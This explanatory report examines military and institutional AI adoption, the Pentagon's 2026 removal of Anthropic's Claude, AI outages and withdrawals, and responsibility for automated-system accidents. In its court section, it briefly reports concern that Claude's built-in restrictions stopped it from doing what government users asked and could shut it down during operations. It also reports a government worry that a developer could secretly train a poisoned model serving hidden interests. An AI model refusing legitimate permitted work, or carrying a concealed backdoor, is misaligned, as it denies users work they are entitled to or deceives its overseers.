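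The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in September, to bring the services' scattered drone programmes together under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that sets a deadline of 1 October 2027 for a first working version and calls for new military careers in robotics. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't pass a law. Careers and commands tend to outlast the technology that prompted them, so the people in them could keep supporting autonomous weapons even if the weapons performed badly.

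### The argument over speed

Officials who want faster adoption argue that an enemy who decides faster will kill American soldiers, and that a force that waits for perfect software will fight with old software. Soldiers also find faults in the field that laboratory tests would miss, so Hegseth wants feedback within days and frequent updates. Stanley argues that AI helps leaders make better decisions as well as faster ones. Trump's memorandum adds that AI can spare civilians by making strikes more precise, and that America's competitors use it with little regard for human oversight.

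The case for targeting software is partly convincing. If the targeting process takes an hour, a missile launcher that moves every 20 minutes will escape and may then fire. Human analysts working from paper maps and old lists also choose the wrong buildings. If the software reduced such errors, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths.

But an order to move faster everywhere also covers fixed targets such as bridges and headquarters, which can still be struck a day later. To test the claim about sparing civilians, the Pentagon could compare civilian deaths per strike with and without the software for similar kinds of target. Until it publishes such a comparison, the claim is plausible but unproven.

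Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing came after a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, had drawn attention to AI in targeting. The witnesses' concern fits the experiments on automation bias, but those experiments cannot show how large the problem was in Iran.

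Other critics focus on what Congress has failed to find out or require. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, list what legislators should ask Pentagon officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Such basic questions still needed asking in November, months after the campaign began, which is a sign of weak accountability. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome Senate attempts to restrict how the Pentagon develops and uses AI, but think they leave important gaps in protecting civilians.

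GAO found in a separate review that the Pentagon and three other agencies were not prepared to collect lessons from their AI purchases, because their policies did not require it. An agency that keeps no such record may agree to the same bad terms twice, for example on who owns the data or how much testing the supplier must allow. Such records matter more when the Pentagon wants new models every few weeks.

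### What slows adoption down

The orders require the Pentagon to move much faster than it does now. Computing power is one of the biggest constraints, according to Mazol. The Pentagon can't train a model on classified data in an ordinary commercial data centre, and in September it was still asking Congress to pay for secure ones. Stanley said that the department was good at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply chains, which it would need to do for a war lasting months. The Pentagon also took almost nine months from the portal's launch to add ChatGPT and Grok. The 30-day target applies to new models, not new suppliers, but the delay suggests that it will be hard to meet.

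These obstacles offer some reassurance to anyone who fears that armed forces will adopt AI too quickly. An army can declare itself "AI-first" in a strategy long before its soldiers work differently, and many of the 378 AI uses that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026 are probably small or experimental.

Yet the shortages seem to hold back supervision more than use. The office that runs Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme for making its AI systems safe and trustworthy, had filled three of its ten posts by February, Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The programme's main coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of GAO's findings, *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). In April 2026, 29 of the programme's 64 planned tasks were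 incomplete. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. The number of Maven users doubled while the seven posts were vacant.

Under the reorganisation, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who is in charge of responsible use, has reported since August 2025 to the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth told the same under secretary to set up the board that waives requirements.

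The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The projects included software for recognising targets (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). In four cases, respondents said that no requirements for the project matched the Responsible AI principles, and in three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). The Marine Corps said that tools for checking AI were not available on classified networks, where much of the most dangerous work happens. The Air Force said that suppliers would not reveal enough about their models' data and design.

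Ten projects out of 378 cannot represent the whole department, and GAO does not claim they do. Nine of the ten organisations had also set up oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so. GAO recommended giving the council a charter and dealing with the staff shortage, and the Pentagon accepted both recommendations.

In 2022 the Pentagon argued that responsible use would speed up adoption, because soldiers adopt tools they trust. The January strategy mostly treats checks as obstacles. If the earlier view was right, an accident caused by haste could slow adoption more than the checks would have.

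### China, Ukraine and Israel

Very little is public about how China's armed forces use AI. Researchers at Georgetown University examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020 and found purchases for uses including autonomous vehicles and intelligence analysis. The contracts show what the military ordered, but not whether it worked or who supervised it, so they neither support nor refute the claim in Trump's memorandum that competitors neglect human oversight.

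In Ukraine, jamming has done more than any strategy document to reduce human control of drones. A pilot steers a small attack drone by radio and often loses the link as the drone nears its target. Software on the drone can lock on to the target the pilot has chosen and fly the last stretch alone. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. With a gain that large, a commander short of drones is unlikely to wait for a directive before using the software. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because a person still chooses the target, but once the link is lost nobody can call it back if a civilian walks into view.

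Israel is the only one of these countries whose insiders have described how long they spent on each target. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian news outlet, quoted intelligence officers on a system called Lavender, which had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the officers said they often checked only that the person was a man. They knew from a sample that the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

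The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The officers were few and anonymous, and they described the early part of the war, so their habits may not have been typical. Neither they nor the army said how many names officers reviewed and rejected.

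## What happens when an AI system is withdrawn

Withdrawing an AI system is the most direct test of whether an institution depends on it. Adoption figures show only how many people use the system. After a withdrawal, the institution has to do the work another way or leave it undone, and outsiders can sometimes see which. Withdrawals are rare because institutions seldom give up a tool that works, and most recorded cases had unusual causes.

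An institution can depend on a particular AI supplier, on AI in general, or on AI because its staff have lost the skills to work without it. In a hypothetical case, ten analysts use AI to sort 3,000 satellite images a day, and each could once sort 60 a day without it.

| What the office loses | Images sorted per day | Extra analysts needed to reach 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier's model, with an equally good rival available | 3,000, after the switch | 0 |
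| All AI, with skills intact | 600 | 40 |
| All AI, after the whole profession has become a fifth slower | 480 | 53 |

An office that gets through the loss of one supplier has learned nothing about the other two rows.

### Two limits in a contract

The best-documented withdrawal is the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's model Claude in 2026. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that it was the first frontier model on classified government networks.

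Anthropic and the Pentagon later went to court, so an unusual amount of their correspondence is public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

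Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. It also said that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

The Pentagon replied that the law and the military chain of command should decide how it uses its tools. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. He also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war.

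The evidence in court did not support that last fear. The Pentagon runs a fixed copy of the model, and Anthropic cannot see what users ask it, alter it or switch it off. The two limits were written terms with no technical enforcement. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. A developer could train a model to secretly serve someone's interests, and testing might miss it. But the government produced no evidence that Anthropic intended to do this, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

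### The order to remove Claude

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave them three days to accept his terms. If they refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it. His threat to compel supply probably means that he expected Claude to be hard to replace, although he also said that he had many other suppliers.

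Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to do so, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two different laws. The government had typically reserved this designation for firms tied to foreign adversaries. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave all its units 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. Amodei had offered more than once to help with a handover.

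Several civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it had no list of either ready.

These civilian agencies and the Pentagon were responding to the same presidential order about the same product, so the difference in speed suggests that the way a model is used affects how quickly it can be withdrawn. An agency can block a chatbot in an afternoon, but a model that other software calls on many times a day takes much longer to replace. The civilian agencies' speed alone does not show that they did without AI, because their staff may have switched to another chatbot.

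The ban was also narrower than Hegseth first announced. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The designation also did not stop them from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national-security system. Code that Claude wrote may therefore still be running in places that no longer use Claude.

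### A missed deadline

In early June, three months into the 180 days, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September, nine days after the deadline, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

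The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. If the removal ended around then, it was roughly 34 days late. The Pentagon has not explained the delay, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays the likely reason from the BBC's report, that Claude was built into several different systems. A former defence official told the BBC that such tools are not plug-and-play and that removing one after integration is painful.

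Accounts of the last few months conflict. According to the Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, several sources told the BBC that Claude remained in use until early October for sorting satellite and drone images and helping to identify possible targets, including in operations against Iran. Maven does this kind of work, but Michael said in September that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago".

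Both accounts could be true if Claude stayed in other systems that do similar work, or if a few military commands kept an old connection after most had switched. But if the replacements were still in testing in June, "months ago" can hardly mean more than three months. Michael had a reason to make the change sound smooth, and the BBC's sources were anonymous. No public information settles which account is right. Either way, an outsider could not find out which company's model had helped propose a particular target in September, which is a problem for accountability.

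The use of Claude against Iran is the clearest sign of dependence in the affair. For months the armed forces relied in combat on a product that their own leadership had called an unacceptable risk. That is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, but it makes sense if commanders expected switching Claude off mid-campaign to do more harm than keeping it.

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had applied a law about adversaries who might sabotage a system more broadly than it allows. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent Anthropic on 4 March, the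 day after the formal designation, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

Lin's August ruling, like her provisional block on the ban in March, left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. The Pentagon therefore did not have to take Claude back and could continue removing it.

The case over the second designation, made under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement in wartime.

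On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority said the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's views on regulation. The judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes their concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

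A model that refuses an order in battle could get people killed. But the one refusal that government lawyers stressed in California happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, not the one made for national-security work.

The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the 2018 law as covering suppliers who might secretly sabotage or manipulate a product, not a contractor who openly enforces its own terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Seventeen former national-security officials from both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling threatens every defence contractor. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted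 that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing. No decision seems to have followed by early December.

### Replacing one AI with another

Michael conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He reasoned that any supplier can fall behind its rivals, which would leave soldiers with the weaker product.

The Pentagon depended on Anthropic, but it ended that dependence in about seven months. It had unusual advantages: three rivals made comparable models, money was not a serious obstacle, and Claude kept running throughout the handover. By contrast, Constantin reports that Indian developers lost two Anthropic models overnight when the US government ordered the company to suspend them in June.

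Nobody has published what the migration cost or whether the new models make more mistakes. Michael said that people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. He is not a neutral judge, and users' preferences are weak evidence of accuracy. The government also remained interested in Anthropic's technology. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April, while other parts of the Pentagon were supposed to be removing Claude.

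Maven kept gaining users while the Pentagon was removing Claude. Claude's work went to other AI models rather than back to people, so the removal gives no evidence about whether analysts could sort the images themselves.

The change also removed a supplier that had insisted on limits. People who consider those limits a useful check on the armed forces will see this as a loss of control, while those who think only elected officials should set them will see it as a gain. Either way, companies that hope to sell AI to the Pentagon now know that they may lose business if they insist on such limits.

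### When the service fails

Outages remove AI without warning or a handover. For more than ten hours on 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and the models OpenAI rents to other companies worked badly or not at all for many users. OpenAI said on its status page that a routine operating system update had cut many of its servers off from the network.

Customers with a contract for a second model could have switched to it that morning, while those without one had to wait or work by hand. The failed requests in OpenAI's records are good evidence of a shared weakness, but the records don't cover what customers did instead, so it is hard to judge from the outage how much anyone depended on the service.

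The effects of an outage are easier to measure in financial markets. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao compared trading in American shares during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. Trading volume fell during the outages, and it fell more for companies that had just released news. They infer that some investors were using ChatGPT to digest the news. The study measures use more than dependence, because an investor can often wait an hour without losing much. Outages of a few hours may also be a poor guide to longer ones. They may overstate the effect in some offices, because people have no time to find a substitute, and hide it in others, where staff put the work off until later in the day.

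A second supplier helps only if it does not fail at the same time as the first. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. Cloudflare's software crashed because an automatically generated file had doubled in size and exceeded a limit. Cloudflare restored most traffic after about three hours and full service after nearly six. A company that kept Claude as its backup for ChatGPT could have lost both at once, because both relied on a supplier the company might not have known it depended on. The exit plans that some regulators require of banks would have to cover their suppliers' own suppliers to be useful.

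### Italy without ChatGPT

To learn how much people depend on AI in general, rather than on one particular system, researchers need a case in which AI disappears and no other AI replaces it. Italy came close to such a case at the end of March 2023, when its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for the processing and saw no effective check on users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after making changes.

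David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the ban's effect in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), using the hourly GitHub output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. They compared the change in the Italians' output with the change elsewhere over the same days, so that anything affecting all the countries equally would cancel out. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered.

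Although output fell by half, its quick recovery makes it unclear how much programmers depended on ChatGPT. The recovery has at least two possible explanations. Programmers may have gone back to working as they had four months earlier, before ChatGPT existed, or they may have regained access to it. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in the use of tools for getting around internet blocks, and the time programmers spent setting up those tools may explain some of the lost output. GitHub's own AI assistant, Copilot, also remained legal.

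Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), casts some doubt on the first result. Using daily data on more than 36,000 users, they found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. One possible reason is that beginners had been losing time on bad suggestions they could not recognise, while experts had used the tool for chores they understood. The larger sample is probably more reliable, and it does not support the idea that output halves when AI is withdrawn.

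Either way, the ban came when dependence on AI was at a very early stage. Hardly any companies had built their procedures around a four-month-old chatbot, and programmers had not had time to lose their skills. The effect would presumably be larger if a government today blocked coding agents at a company that has used them to triple its output of code changes, but no one has tested this.

### Polish doctors without their assistant

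Evidence on lost skills comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the doctor had AI available. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The study covered 19 experienced doctors.

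| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided doctors found an adenoma in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examinations, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

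The doctors may have come to rely on the marks on the screen and searched less carefully when there were none. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of clinics that went without AI throughout. The total number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Patients in the two periods could also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture.

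The last row of the table is another reason for caution. Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection, yet these doctors found adenomas less often *with* AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Either their skills had declined so much that AI no longer made up for it, or something else, such as heavier workloads, had lowered detection in both groups. The 6-point fall is therefore better treated as a warning than as a measurement of how much skill the doctors lost.

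Three months is also a short time in which to lose an ability that takes years to build. The doctors may instead have lost a habit of attention, which a few weeks of unaided work might restore. The researchers did not follow them long enough to find out. The difference matters to a hospital deciding whether it could ever switch the system off, because a refresher course costs far less than retraining a generation of specialists.

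If the loss is real, it also distorts how hospitals judge the system. A manager who looked only at the months after its introduction would see adenoma detection rates of 25.3 percent with AI and 22.4 percent without, and conclude that AI was finding adenomas that doctors missed. The comparison would be correct, and switching the system off the next day would make care worse, but the manager would not see that the same doctors had once done better alone. To notice that, a hospital has to measure how well its staff work unaided before it introduces the system, and keep some of them working unaided afterwards.

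## Accidents and who answered for them

Suppose a doctor who has come to rely on an AI system to mark tumours misses one that the system left unmarked. The patient might blame the doctor for not looking harder, the hospital for buying the system or the manufacturer for selling it. Some philosophers argue that when a machine learns for itself, it may be unfair to blame any of them.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

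Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. The maker of a conventional machine meets this condition because she decided how it works, though responsibility passes to the operator if he ignores the instructions. But a machine that learns keeps changing after it leaves the factory, so neither maker nor operator can predict its behaviour, however careful they are. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

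Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose badly, and the officer who launched it did not choose the target, so blaming either may be unfair. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believes that a just war requires someone to answer for such deaths, so he thinks armies should not use these weapons.

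The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish expects a different outcome. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. The operator protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been watching a television show on her phone, but Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

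### The reply from law

Many lawyers answer that the law can hold people responsible for harm they didn't predict. Employers pay for their employees' mistakes, and a tiger's owner pays for the harm it does, however strong the cage was. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a senior person could agree in advance to take the blame for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Rebecca Crootof proposes in *War Torts* (2016) that states pay for serious harm by such weapons whether or not anyone was at fault. Commanders can also be held responsible for their own choices, such as deploying a weapon that nobody has tested properly.

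This reply does not fully answer Sparrow's question of who deserves punishment. A general who signed for a weapon in good faith might still not deserve prison for its unforeseeable mistake. But a rule that makes somebody explain the harm and pay for it would provide most of what victims need, and would give institutions a reason to be careful. The reply seems right about what the law could do, though we have to look at actual accidents to see what it has done.

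Accident reports are good evidence of how failures unfold, because investigators can question witnesses and recover computer records. But they can't reliably show how often a system fails, because nobody writes a report when it works. They also seldom show whether people alone would have done better. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly tracked the plane as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending.

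The software in the flash crash, at Knight Capital, in British post offices and in the Patriot missile system followed fixed rules and did not learn. By Matthias's reasoning, someone should have been responsible in each case.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The two main US market regulators reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (SEC and CFTC, 2010). At 2:32 pm, an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the market. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and sold all the contracts in about 20 minutes. The firm had once taken more than five hours to sell that many, using human traders as well as programs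 that took price into account.

The program in effect treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. In an invented example, 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, buy these contracts and trade them among themselves. If that raises volume to 60,000, the program sells 5,400, even though no new buyers want to keep the contracts. Something similar happened at 2:45 pm, when high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings.

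The futures fell by more than 5 percent in under five minutes. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Individual shares took longer to recover. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their level minutes before, some at a penny or less. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically, and their staff had to decide whether to resume without being able to tell whether the prices reflected real news or a fault.

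Nobody could have judged within those 14 seconds what was happening. One automated rule made the fall in prices worse and another interrupted it, which is why regulators later introduced more trading halts.

The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, but an investor who had sold at half price bore the loss. Regulators did not charge the investment firm, because selling quickly broke no rule. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. He had placed large orders that he meant to cancel, a form of deception called spoofing. He pleaded guilty, forfeited about $12.9 million, and spent four months in jail and a year in home detention. The regulators' report on the crash never mentioned him, and many economists doubt that he did much to cause it.

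### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained how in its order against the company (2013). Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had activated Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened at 9:30, the switch turned Power Peg on again on the server the technician had missed.

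The servers split each customer's order into smaller ones and were supposed to stop once the customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the shares traded and did not retest Power Peg, so when Power Peg ran, it kept sending orders after the customer's order had been filled. The server running it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

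Knight's staff had the authority to stop the system throughout, and 45 minutes was long enough to disconnect a server, but they did not understand the fault. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Once the losses began, staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no written procedure for disconnecting first and investigating later.

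Knight's shareholders bore most of the loss. Within days, the company needed a $400 million rescue that left them with a small part of the business, and it merged with a rival the next year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million under a 2010 rule that requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to control the risks of their trading systems. It charged no individual and did not name the technician.

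This case best supports the lawyers' reply. The rule made the broker responsible for its system, so the SEC did not have to find out which employee was to blame. The broker also bore nearly all of the loss, which gave its competitors a strong reason to check their own servers.

### Horizon and the sub-postmasters

In Britain the law placed responsibility on the wrong people. The government-owned Post Office runs most of its branches through self-employed sub-postmasters. From 1999 it gave them Horizon, an accounting system built by a subsidiary of the Japanese firm Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon sometimes made money appear to be missing from a branch. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters make up the difference, and prosecuted many for theft or false accounting.

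Unlike the traders at Knight, sub-postmasters had months or years to notice that something was wrong, and many did. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, phoned the helpline 91 times as his apparent shortfall grew to about £26,000. He could see the totals on his screen but not the records behind them. He also could not know that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts from outside, which the Post Office denied for years. In 2007 the High Court ruled against him, and he went bankrupt after being left with a bill of £321,000 for the Post Office's legal costs.

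Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament removed that requirement, and courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A defendant without access to Horizon's records could hardly provide such evidence. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon evidence. Some judges and jurors may have had the same automation bias as people in the experiments, but the presumption also required them to start by trusting the computer.

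In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that Horizon's faults had caused false shortfalls and that its original version was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024. The first volume of the report from Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry (2025) found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. By then the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation, mostly with taxpayers' money. The Post Office's former chief executive, Paula Vennells, had lost her royal honour, but police had charged nobody at the Post Office or Fujitsu.

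Horizon fits Elish's argument closely, because the person using the system took the blame for its fault. It also shows that a law assigning responsibility does little good if the person it makes responsible cannot see the evidence. Michigan's benefits agency similarly asked claimants to disprove accusations it could not support.

### Two aircraft in 2003

In the war in Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The crew fired and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

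The soldiers saw a symbol on a screen and had few ways to check it. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had only a limited picture of what else was in the air. The board also found that the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was too broad, and that training had taught the soldiers to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

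A person formally approved that shot, but it is less clear whether anyone approved the second. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a false missile track had appeared on the battery's screens while the system was set to fire automatically but its launchers were on standby. An officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, and the system fired.

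*Patriot System Performance* (2005), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust it, an approach designed for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriots faced only nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile only once in 10,000 flights, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and a crew that obeyed every alarm would have been wrong almost a third of the time.

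The Patriot's defenders can also cite the board's figures. The batteries appear to have destroyed all nine missiles, any of which could have killed many soldiers, and a crew that hesitated might have let one through. The inquiries do not show whether slower, manual equipment would have saved more lives overall.

No soldier, commander or company is publicly known to have been punished for either death. The reason was the number of people who had contributed, rather than anything unpredictable the machine had learned. They included those who wrote the software's definitions, planned the training and shipped the equipment late, and none of them carried much of the blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. American law also protects the manufacturer. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a military contractor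 is generally not liable for a design that the government approved in reasonable detail, as long as the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the country's south. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, has identified by name at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children. Staff had started sending pupils home after hearing that war had begun. Many parents said they had 30 minutes or less between the first call from the school and the strike. An injured teacher said the second missile came less than a minute after the first.

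The school building had once been part of the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the two, and a 2018 satellite image shows a football pitch and playground markings. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

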